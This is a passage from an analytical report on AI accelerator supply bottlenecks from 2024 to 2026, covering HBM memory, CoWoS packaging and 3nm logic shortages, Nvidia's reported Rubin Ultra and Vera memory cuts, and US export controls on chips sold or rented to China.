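| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. Demand for memory rose as Nvidia moved to accelerators that carried much more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a B300 has 288.

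These percentages are shares of supply taken by four companies, so they are an imperfect measure of shortage. The 64 percent for late 2024 does not mean that the rest of the HBM went unsold, because Chinese firms were stockpiling it before American export restrictions took effect that December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks in that month alone. When those buyers dropped out, the four designers' share rose partly because they had less competition for the memory.

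Other evidence indicates that memory was still short. Epoch AI reports that all three manufacturers had effectively sold out and that large customers had offered to finance SK Hynix's expansion, including the cost of its EUV machines. Customers would be unlikely to make such offers if they could simply order enough memory.

TSMC's advanced factories were busy in 2024 and 2025 even though AI's share of their output was low, because most of their wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment. AI firms could obtain more wafers by outbidding those customers, so Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint". They had no comparable group of buyers to outbid for HBM or CoWoS.

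Nvidia also fared much better than its competitors in obtaining HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's HBM consumption rose from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025. Consumption by all other buyers, including those in China, grew only from about $10 billion to $11 billion, while the total market nearly doubled. Nvidia's rivals therefore probably had more reason than Nvidia to economise on memory.

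### What the components cost

The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Within that total, spending on memory rose from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, on packaging from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion, and on logic from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion.

Memory made up about 60 percent of component costs in 2025, so its price matters far more than gallium's. If HBM doubled in price and designers changed nothing, an average accelerator's components would cost about 60 percent more. Packaging was 18 percent of component costs in 2024, but by the end of that year it was limiting production.

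Memory's share of quarterly costs rose from 52 to 63 percent over the period Epoch AI examined. When the supply of oil fell during the oil shocks, oil's rising share of spending was a sign that buyers could not easily replace it. Memory's rising share is more ambiguous because the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew, and designers chose to put more of it into each new chip. The increase alone is therefore not enough to estimate an elasticity of substitution.

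### Why there are two figures for packaging

Epoch AI puts the four designers' share of CoWoS at over 90 percent for the whole year, which includes the early months when supply was tight, and at 80 to 85 percent for the period from the second quarter of 2025, after TSMC's expansion.

The choice of dates explains another difference. Epoch AI's quarterly method implies that about 640,000 packaging wafers were supplied in calendar 2025, of which the four designers used roughly 560,000, or 87 percent. The annual method moves the supply period back eight weeks to match the chips sold in 2025. Because capacity was growing quickly, this earlier period contains only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Dividing the same 560,000 by 600,000 gives 93 percent. This reconciliation is approximate because the two methods also treat inventories differently, but it shows that the figures are compatible.

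Epoch AI's timing assumptions are rough. For logic, it assumes a lag of ten weeks in its quarterly method, sixteen in its annual method, and twelve in its FAQ. This imprecision matters little for an input of which AI uses about a tenth, but it can matter a good deal for a quarterly share close to 100 percent. In many of the simulations for the first quarter of 2025, the four designers use more packaging than TSMC could supply. The 97 percent figure for memory in late 2025 depends on assigning most of Nvidia's January inventory to the preceding quarter, which Epoch AI acknowledges may overstate consumption.

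The annual totals are more reliable. TrendForce estimates Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, and Epoch AI estimates it at 69 percent. For Google's packaging in the same year, JP Morgan estimates 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI 81,000, though JP Morgan may be including chips that Broadcom makes for other customers. The estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce and also checks its results against estimates from both.

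More fundamentally, the method can only detect shortages of packaging, memory and logic, the three components it counts. Its finding that packaging and then memory limited production therefore does not rule out shortages of other inputs. The method assigns substrates, circuit boards and power parts a fixed cost per chip, so a lack of T-glass would not show up as a shortage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* also excludes networking, cooling and other data-centre equipment, and it does not track chips designed by Meta, Microsoft or Huawei.

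### Three-nanometre logic in 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's next accelerators, Rubin, moved to the 3nm process. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers consumption only to the end of 2025, so evidence for later periods comes from company statements and the press.

Reporting from 2026 supports the forecast. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reported that TSMC could produce 160,000 to 175,000 3nm wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 133,000 a month. The TechNode figure measures capacity and Epoch's measures shipments, but together they suggest that supply had grown substantially and demand had grown faster. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes C.C. Wei as saying in June,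 "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3nm and 2nm capacity and of CoWoS packaging. Amazon's chip unit had nevertheless obtained more 3nm capacity, so individual buyers could still increase their supply.

TSMC is expanding, but slowly by the AI industry's standards. It plans an additional 3nm factory in Tainan that will begin volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's October earnings call. A factory in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* reports that TSMC also intends to convert 5nm capacity to 3nm before then. Conversion is faster than building a factory, but it reduces capacity for Blackwell chips in order to make their successors.

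Memory was also still in short supply. In November, the article *Компания TSMC рассматривает возможность выхода на рынок микросхем памяти* (2026) on the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported that Micron expected the shortage to last until at least 2028. At Nvidia's request, TSMC was considering making memory itself.

These reports make it hard to tell which input limited production in late 2026. One designer may be waiting for memory while another waits for logic, and suppliers may sell out because buyers reserve everything they might need. The shortages also affect one another. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* reports that TSMC considers shortages of memory, packaging capacity and electricity when deciding how many factories to build, so a lack of memory today may limit the supply of logic in a few years.

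The order of the shortages would have been difficult to predict from the HHI. EUV lithography has the highest index, but there is no sign that it was the binding input between 2024 and 2026. CoWoS packaging has a much higher index than HBM, yet TSMC relieved the first packaging shortage within a few quarters, while three competing memory makers have not ended the HBM shortage. Advanced logic went from a soft constraint to a serious one in about a year, which is less time than it takes to design a new chip.

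## Chip specifications changed by the memory shortage

In 2026 the trade press began to report that Nvidia was reducing the memory in its upcoming products. These reports are the most direct evidence so far that a shortage has changed a chip's specification, but they are hard to interpret because the same products are under other pressures.

### Why HBM is scarce

An HBM stack has 8, 12 or 16 thin memory dies on top of a base die, and engineers call it 8-high, 12-high or 16-high. The memory dies are DRAM, the working memory of almost every phone and computer, but HBM has a far wider connection to the processor than ordinary DRAM does. In the industry standard for HBM4, the generation that reached the market in 2026, each stack has 2,048 data lines that each carry 8 gigabits a second, or about 2 terabytes a second in total. SemiAnalysis explains that this width gives HBM more bandwidth per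 package than any other memory, even when the individual lines are fairly slow.

Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*, a hardware commentator's post, estimates that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can ruin the rest. With a hypothetical 99 percent success rate per layer, about 92 percent of 8-layer stacks would work, compared with 89 percent of 12-layer stacks.

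SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can use the same wafers for HBM or for ordinary DRAM, so the supply of HBM depends partly on the price of server memory. Buyers had more bargaining power in May 2025, when Nvidia opened negotiations for 2026. That changed in the third quarter, when cloud companies began stocking up on DDR5, according to TrendForce research in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. DDR5 server modules eventually became more profitable than HBM. If a customer rejects its HBM price, a memory maker can therefore make DDR5 instead, as Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* explains. By Borecraft's ratio, HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue from a wafer.

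Memory makers also have reason to expand cautiously, because the shortage could be followed by overcapacity (Howell, 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*). TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

Qualification limits supply further, and Nvidia made it harder by asking for memory much faster than the standard. In January 2026, TrendForce reported that Nvidia wanted more than 11 gigabits a second per line and that all three manufacturers had gone back to redesign their HBM4. TrendForce still expected all three to qualify, with Samsung first, according to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26*. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's Rubin accelerator to have only two suppliers, with SK Hynix providing about 70 percent of the HBM4 and Samsung the rest, according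 to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. That forecast leaves out Micron, the third manufacturer. If Micron dropped out because of the speed target, Nvidia's specification reduced its choice of suppliers.

### Rubin Ultra's memory

Rubin Ultra is the planned successor to Rubin, which has 288 gigabytes of HBM4. When Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra in March 2025, it planned to give each GPU package four logic dies and a terabyte of HBM4E, a faster version of HBM4, in 16 stacks. Nvidia was still exhibiting this version a year later, according to *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* in Tom's Hardware.

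The first reported change was to Nvidia's Rubin Ultra GPU, and it had little to do with memory supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* relays a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia had replaced the four-die package with a two-die one because the larger package was too hard to manufacture. A package that large can warp, according to Wccftech, and Nvidia could get the same total memory and computing power by mounting two of the smaller packages on a board.

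TrendForce reported on 4 August 2026 that Nvidia had planned on 12-high HBM4E until the middle of the year, but from the third quarter also considered 8-high HBM4E, 12-high HBM4 and 8-high HBM4. It attributed the change to a general DRAM shortage expected in 2027 and doubts about how soon 12-high HBM4E would pass its tests and reach good yields. Six days later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 or 256 gigabytes of memory and fewer than 16 stacks. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported on 8 September that Nvidia was moving towards 8-high stacks.

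The 8-high design is still unconfirmed, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a new memory capacity for Rubin Ultra. In November 2026, Nvidia's product page for the Vera Rubin system listed the memory of the ordinary Rubin GPU but not of the Ultra. Nvidia also omitted memory capacity and bandwidth when it announced the Rubin HPC GPU that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026).

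When Nvidia told Tom's Hardware in July that "Our roadmap is intact", it was responding to a report that the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra would be late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) notes that the statement could refer to either the original roadmap or a revised one. Chief executive Jensen Huang denied that Vera Rubin was late but did not address the reports about Rubin Ultra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

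### How much of the reduction comes from the shortage

A fall from a terabyte to 192 gigabytes would be a cut of more than 80 percent, but the shortage would account for only part of it. A terabyte in 16 stacks means 64 gigabytes per stack, which requires 16-high HBM4E with 4 gigabytes in each layer. At the same 4 gigabytes a layer, 12-high stacks would give 768 gigabytes, so the 12-high plan that TrendForce describes was already below Nvidia's public figure. Wccftech mentions rumours of problems with memory capacity and yields, which may explain the difference. Rubin's 12-high HBM4 stacks hold 36 gigabytes, or 3 gigabytes a layer. If the two-die Rubin Ultra has eight stacks, as Rubin does, the reported changes fit together as follows:

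| Design | Memory per package | Memory per logic die | Main reported reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies, 16 stacks, 16-high HBM4E | 1,024 GB | 256 GB | original announcement |
| Two dies, 8 stacks, 16-high HBM4E | 512 GB | 256 GB | package hard to manufacture |
| Two dies, 8 stacks, 12-high HBM4E | 384 GB | 192 GB | unclear, possibly yield |
| Two dies, 8 stacks, 8-high HBM4E | 256 GB | 128 GB | DRAM shortage and cost |
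| Two dies, 8 stacks, 8-high HBM4 | 192 GB | 96 GB | doubts about HBM4E being ready |

The last two rows match the capacities reported by The Information, which suggests that the assumption of eight stacks is right. Both versions would have less memory than the Rubin they are supposed to succeed. But Nvidia halves the original terabyte by dividing one large package into two, which leaves the memory per logic die unchanged. The change from 12-high to 8-high stacks fits the shortage best, since it removes a third of the memory in each stack.

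Another reason Nvidia might choose 8-high HBM4E is that taller stacks are harder to make, and it wants to be sure of having the faster memory on time. TrendForce reports that Nvidia puts speed ahead of shipping more GPUs for Rubin Ultra. HBM4E would run each data line at 14 to 16 gigabits a second, compared with 8 to 11.7 for Rubin's memory and 11 or 12 for improved HBM4. According to TrendForce's *Rubin Ultra HBM Specs in Flux as Supply Tightens* (2026), tests in the second half of 2026 would determine the final specification.

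Wang's report attributes the change to rising memory costs, which are partly a result of the shortage. Memory makes up most of an accelerator's component cost, so its price alone can justify a redesign, unlike the price of gallium or T-glass.

The evidence is weaker than the number of articles suggests. TrendForce does not identify its sources, Tom's Hardware relays The Information and SemiAnalysis, and one TrendForce news item cites a Polinews article that itself cites TrendForce. The timing is somewhat better evidence. Nvidia reportedly kept the 12-high plan for more than a year and reconsidered it when suppliers were planning their 2027 output, but the doubts about HBM4E arose at the same time. The case that the shortage caused the change would be stronger if Nvidia returned to taller stacks once DRAM became plentiful and HBM4E was already in production, because the delay in qualification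 could not explain that.

### What a shorter stack gains and gives up

Suppose that Nvidia has 960 working HBM4E dies and puts 16 stacks on each GPU, as in the original announcement. A 12-high GPU needs 192 dies and an 8-high GPU needs 128:

| | 12-high | 8-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs from 960 memory dies | 5 | 7.5 |
| Memory per GPU | 768 GB | 512 GB |
| Memory in all GPUs together | 3,840 GB | 3,840 GB |
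| Stacks per GPU | 16 | 16 |
| Stacks in all GPUs together | 80 | 120 |

With eight stacks per GPU, the same dies would make 10 GPUs with taller stacks or 15 with shorter ones. The shorter stacks give Nvidia 50 percent more GPUs, each with a third less memory. Each GPU's bandwidth stays the same if the data lines run at the same speed, because it depends on the number of stacks, not their height. The fleet's total bandwidth therefore rises 50 percent, while its total memory capacity stays the same.

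The 8-high GPU may be a good choice for a model that an operator already divides among several GPUs. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Two 12-high GPUs have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which leaves 536 for the KV cache. Three 8-high GPUs have the same total, and together they can read their memory 50 percent faster and do 50 percent more arithmetic. However, the operator has to power and cool three GPUs instead of two, and a slow interconnect would take away some of the added speed.

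Replacing 12-high GPUs with a larger number of 8-high ones works out worse for an operator that keeps a full copy of a smaller model on each GPU. A 400-gigabyte model leaves 368 gigabytes for the KV cache on a 12-high GPU but only 112 on an 8-high one. Five 12-high GPUs therefore have 1,840 gigabytes for users' conversations, while seven and a half 8-high GPUs, with the same total memory, have only 840 because the extra copies of the model take up the difference. The operator can avoid this loss by spreading each copy over several GPUs, but the GPUs then have to communicate more. *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) notes that cloud companies and AI developers might have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

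GPUs in the same rack can exchange data much faster than GPUs in different racks. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs, and using 8-high memory stacks reduces each rack's total memory by a third. The Kyber rack would have more than made up for this by connecting 144 GPUs, but SemiAnalysis reports that trouble with its circuit board has delayed it to 2028.

The extra GPUs also need 50 percent more logic dies and packaging, and both 3nm wafers and CoWoS were in short supply in September 2026. If Nvidia could package only six GPUs in this example, using 8-high stacks in all of them would leave 192 memory dies unused. It could use all 960 dies by building three GPUs with 12-high stacks and three with 8-high stacks. The best stack height therefore depends on how scarce memory is relative to logic dies and packaging, which may be one reason Nvidia has kept several options open.

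### Memory changes in Rubin and Vera

The best-documented change is to the speed of Rubin's memory. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in September 2026 Nvidia lowered the bandwidth on its product page from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second per GPU without explaining why. With eight memory stacks per GPU, this means each data line runs at 9.375 gigabits a second instead of 10.75, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*.

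SemiAnalysis had reported months earlier that SK Hynix and Samsung were struggling to reach the higher speed. This helps explain the reduction, but Nvidia had raised its target from 13 terabytes a second in March 2025 to 22 in January 2026, and the final figure is still 48 percent above the original target. Nvidia cut the bandwidth between GPUs at the same time, which Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes to the difficulty of keeping electrical signals clean.

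Nvidia also reduced the memory of its standard board with eight Rubin GPUs from 2.3 to 2 terabytes. TechRadar suggests that each GPU may have smaller stacks or one of its eight stacks disabled. Seven stacks of 36 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs would give 2,016 gigabytes, so the second explanation fits well. Disabling a stack could also let Nvidia sell packages with one faulty stack, which would improve yield.

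AMD avoided the need for unusually fast memory by using 50% more stacks than Nvidia. Its MI455X accelerator has 12 HBM4 stacks with 432 gigabytes in total and reaches 23.3 terabytes a second, although its data lines run slightly below the standard speed. AMD therefore launched a product that used more HBM per GPU than Nvidia's, even though HBM was scarce. It presumably settled the design before the shortage became severe, and it also needs less memory overall because its sales are smaller.

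The reported change to Vera, the processor that accompanies the Rubin GPUs, fits the shortage explanation better. Vera uses replaceable modules of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM common in phones. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) reports that Nvidia halved the capacity of these modules after suppliers' early plans for 2027 gave it only about 60 percent of the memory it needed. If that estimate refers to full-size modules, Nvidia would have had enough memory for 60 percent of the processors it had planned, and halving the memory on each would raise that to 120 percent.

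TrendForce says that Nvidia's total demand for memory has not fallen and that Nvidia intends to ship more modules. This fits the theory's prediction of how designers respond to a shortage. Nvidia has not confirmed the change, but the wording of its specifications is consistent with it. An earlier datasheet listed 54 terabytes of processor memory for a full rack, while the November product page lists "up to" 54.

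Operators can move parts of the KV cache from the GPUs to this memory, so halving it leaves less room for long or paused conversations. However, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical breakdown on a personal website, calculates that Nvidia had planned three times the processor memory of the previous generation, so half the planned amount is still 1.5 times what that generation had.

TrendForce reports that cloud companies and server manufacturers also reduced the DDR5 in their servers in the first half of 2026, and that several cloud companies are considering less HBM for their next in-house chips. It does not name the companies or give the sizes of the reductions, so the reductions are hard to compare with Nvidia's.

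### Accelerators that avoid HBM or CoWoS

A more drastic response is to build an accelerator without the scarce memory. Nvidia planned one called Rubin CPX, which used GDDR7, the memory found in graphics cards. SemiAnalysis gives it 30 petaflops of low-precision arithmetic against Rubin's 50, but only 2.0 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about a tenth of Rubin's. That is a reasonable compromise for reading a long prompt, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the parameters, but it would be poor at generating the answer one token at a time.

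Rubin CPX did not reach volume production. According to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, Nvidia dropped it from the roadmap in favour of Groq chips, which keep data in on-chip memory, because they have much higher bandwidth. Zuhair also mentions reports that a later CPX might use HBM instead of GDDR7. If those reports are right, Nvidia was considering a return to HBM during the HBM shortage because the cheaper GDDR7 was too slow.

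On-chip memory, or SRAM, is part of the logic die, so it needs no DRAM. It is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. Hashrate Index lists about 500 megabytes of SRAM for each Groq 3 chip, with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes a second. Zuhair gives the bandwidth as 150 terabytes a second, and either figure is several times Rubin's. But a 200-gigabyte model, which fits on a single Rubin GPU, would need 400 Groq chips, not counting the KV cache. Nvidia therefore offers racks of Groq chips as an addition to its Rubin racks. It projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt, but the Rubin racks still need HBM.

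LPDDR offers high capacity but low bandwidth. A Vera processor can have up to 1.5 terabytes of it, five times the memory of a Rubin GPU, but reads it at only 1.2 terabytes a second. TrendForce reports that other chip designers have begun to evaluate LPDDR for AI chips, which is still far from shipping them in volume. LPDDR may not offer much relief, because LPDDR5X is also in short supply, and Nvidia reportedly halved Vera's memory for that reason. GDDR, LPDDR and HBM are all types of DRAM, so a designer who switches between them still competes for the output of the same memory industry.

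Intel's EMIB is a more established alternative for designers who cannot get CoWoS capacity. It connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate where two dies meet, instead of placing one silicon layer under all of them. This needs much less silicon, but dense wiring is available only where there is a bridge. Intel has shipped EMIB in its own products for years. TrendForce's report of overflow from CoWoS covers orders for other companies' AI chips, so it does not show how many of those chips have shipped with EMIB. An accelerator packaged with EMIB needs just as much HBM, and it still needs T-glass because the bridges sit in the substrate.

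## Export controls as a natural experiment

Outsiders can't tell exactly why Nvidia changed Rubin Ultra's memory, because the shortage, rising costs and manufacturing trouble all came at about the same time. US export controls offer a cleaner test, of a kind economists call a natural experiment. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most powerful accelerators to China, while developers in most other countries could still buy them. The decision came from outside the Chinese AI industry and took effect on a known date, so differences that appeared afterwards between Chinese and American developers may be due to the restriction.

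In a real experiment, the treated group is chosen at random, but the US government chose China because it was America's main rival. Chinese developers might also have designed their systems differently from American ones without the controls. American developers faced shortages too, of chip packaging in 2024 and memory in 2025, so the comparison is between a tight limit and a looser one.

### The rules and the chips built to fit them

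The controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MAC\_TOPS} \times b$$

MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and b is the number of bits in each number it handles. Each step counts as two operations. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

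The October 2022 rule applied only to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia only had to get below one of these thresholds. It created the A800 and H800, which contain basically the same silicon as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Chinese developers kept nearly all the arithmetic performance that matters for AI but lost some of the speed at which chips work together.

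The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, banned the A800 and H800 a year later. Under the thresholds that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for January 2025, interconnect no longer matters. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 is controlled. Weaker chips are also controlled if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is too high. The density threshold is 1.6 for a chip with a TPP of 2,400 and 3.2 for one with a TPP of 1,600. Counting density makes it harder to get around the rule by selling many small, powerful chips instead of one large one.

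Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its density is about 2.9. The reason for this specification is much clearer than for Rubin Ultra's, because the H20's TPP is 32 points below a legal threshold. These thresholds did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the original H100.

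The H20 is an odd use of scarce parts because it needs a large logic die, HBM and advanced packaging, yet Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios imply that it has only about 15 percent of the H200's peak computing power. Of the two generations of export-compliant chip, the earlier H800 gives model developers a reason to reduce communication between chips, while the later H20 gives them a reason to reduce arithmetic.

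The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls chipmaking equipment, because restricting finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make their own. The 2022 rule covered some of this equipment, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised that part of the rule. The controls depend largely on whether a factory makes "advanced-node" chips. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the definition BIS updated in December 2024 includes logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM with cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres.

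In the same month, BIS introduced its control on HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, HBM2 generally falls below this limit, while HBM2E and everything newer generally exceeds it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The control does not apply to memory already packaged with a logic die. Huawei therefore can't buy modern HBM for its own accelerators, while a Chinese cloud company may receive the same memory inside a licensed Nvidia product.

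| Date | What BIS restricted or allowed | Main threshold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips, some chipmaking tools | TPP of 4,800 and interconnect of 600 GB/s | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | More chips and tools | TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips | H20, L20 and L2 |
| December 2024 | HBM, more tools | 2 GB/s per mm² of memory | Stockpiling before the deadline |
| April 2025 | The H20 itself | Licence required | Nvidia wrote off its stock |
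| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences | TPP below 21,000 and memory below 6,500 GB/s | Limited H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Remote use of chips abroad | TPP of 12,000,000 in total | Licence deadline in February 2027 |

A worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, doesn't belong in this sequence because BIS never enforced it.

### The H200 in 2026

President Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when he announced that American companies could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips below the new thresholds. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, is below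 them.

The conditions require an exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States. BIS thus treats production as limited, so that a chip for China might mean one fewer for America. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, argued in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

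Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was also restricting imports because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. In August, it began to let in H200s under its own licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allows each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

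On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) quotes the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

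The number of chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed $20,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips, and Kessler had counted very few before that quarter. The smaller figure of 10,000 chips per company is probably a better guide to what Chinese developers could use.

In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted the rental of chips abroad. Chinese companies that could not buy the best accelerators could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that provides "significant" computing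 power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one for most sales of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of remote access, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Chinese companies had nonetheless been renting these chips for years.

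### How much computing power China has

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large systems and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China 15 percent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, though Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative. It assigns systems to countries by location rather than by user, so a data centre in Malaysia whose customers are Chinese counts as Malaysian.

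China's own production is much smaller than Nvidia's. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei could keep its output unchanged and still fall to 2.2 percent if Nvidia's capacity grew 2.4-fold in those two years.

The tool and memory controls both hold Huawei back. Without EUV machines, a Chinese foundry has to make its finest patterns through repeated exposures on older equipment, and every extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Chinese memory manufacturers already produce HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. Even HBM3 is at least a generation behind the HBM4 in Rubin, and the manufacturers may struggle to supply it in volume.

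Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the 910C slightly below the H200, and the B300 has 3.54 times the H200's TPP. If the 910C is treated as equal to the H200, which slightly overstates its performance, the Huawei system has the theoretical peak computing power of about 108 B300s, 1.5 times that of an Nvidia rack with 72.

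Huawei's method uses more electricity. If each Huawei chip drew half as much power as a B300 (an assumed figure), the 384 chips would need 2.7 times as much electricity as Nvidia's 72, for at most 1.5 times the computing power. They also need far more cabling, and programmers have to keep five times as many chips busy. A country with plenty of electricity may accept these drawbacks. But the method makes the memory shortage worse, because every additional accelerator needs its own HBM.

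### Evidence that the controls slow China down

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the total processing performance (TPP) of the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with that of the best one Nvidia could export. The ratio was 23.6 when the best exportable chip was the H20. It fell to 3.54 with the H200, the same as under the original 2022 rule. The ratio compares individual chips, so it is of little use for judging what a developer can do with ten thousand of them. It also leaves out memory.

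In their price comparison, a buyer got 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar from a B300 as from an H20. Nvidia still expected to sell the H20 in large numbers, as shown by the stock it had to write off in 2025. Companies with access to better chips would probably not pay five times as much for the same computing power. The H20's memory explains part of the demand, because it makes the chip better at generating answers than its TPP suggests. Even so, the pattern looks like the high shadow price that theory predicts for an input in short supply.

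Chinese developers have said much the same. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had some reason to stress the obstacle, since it made DeepSeek's results more impressive, but Chinese executives have little to gain from telling Washington that its policy works.

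Sanderson and colleagues also tested whether better algorithms could replace chips. They trained small language models of two sizes with and without various improvements, and calculated how much computation each improvement saved for the same performance. The improvements that helped at both sizes were together worth up to 3.5 times as much computing power. Others, including approaches that help mainly in very large systems, made the smaller model worse and made little net difference to the larger one.

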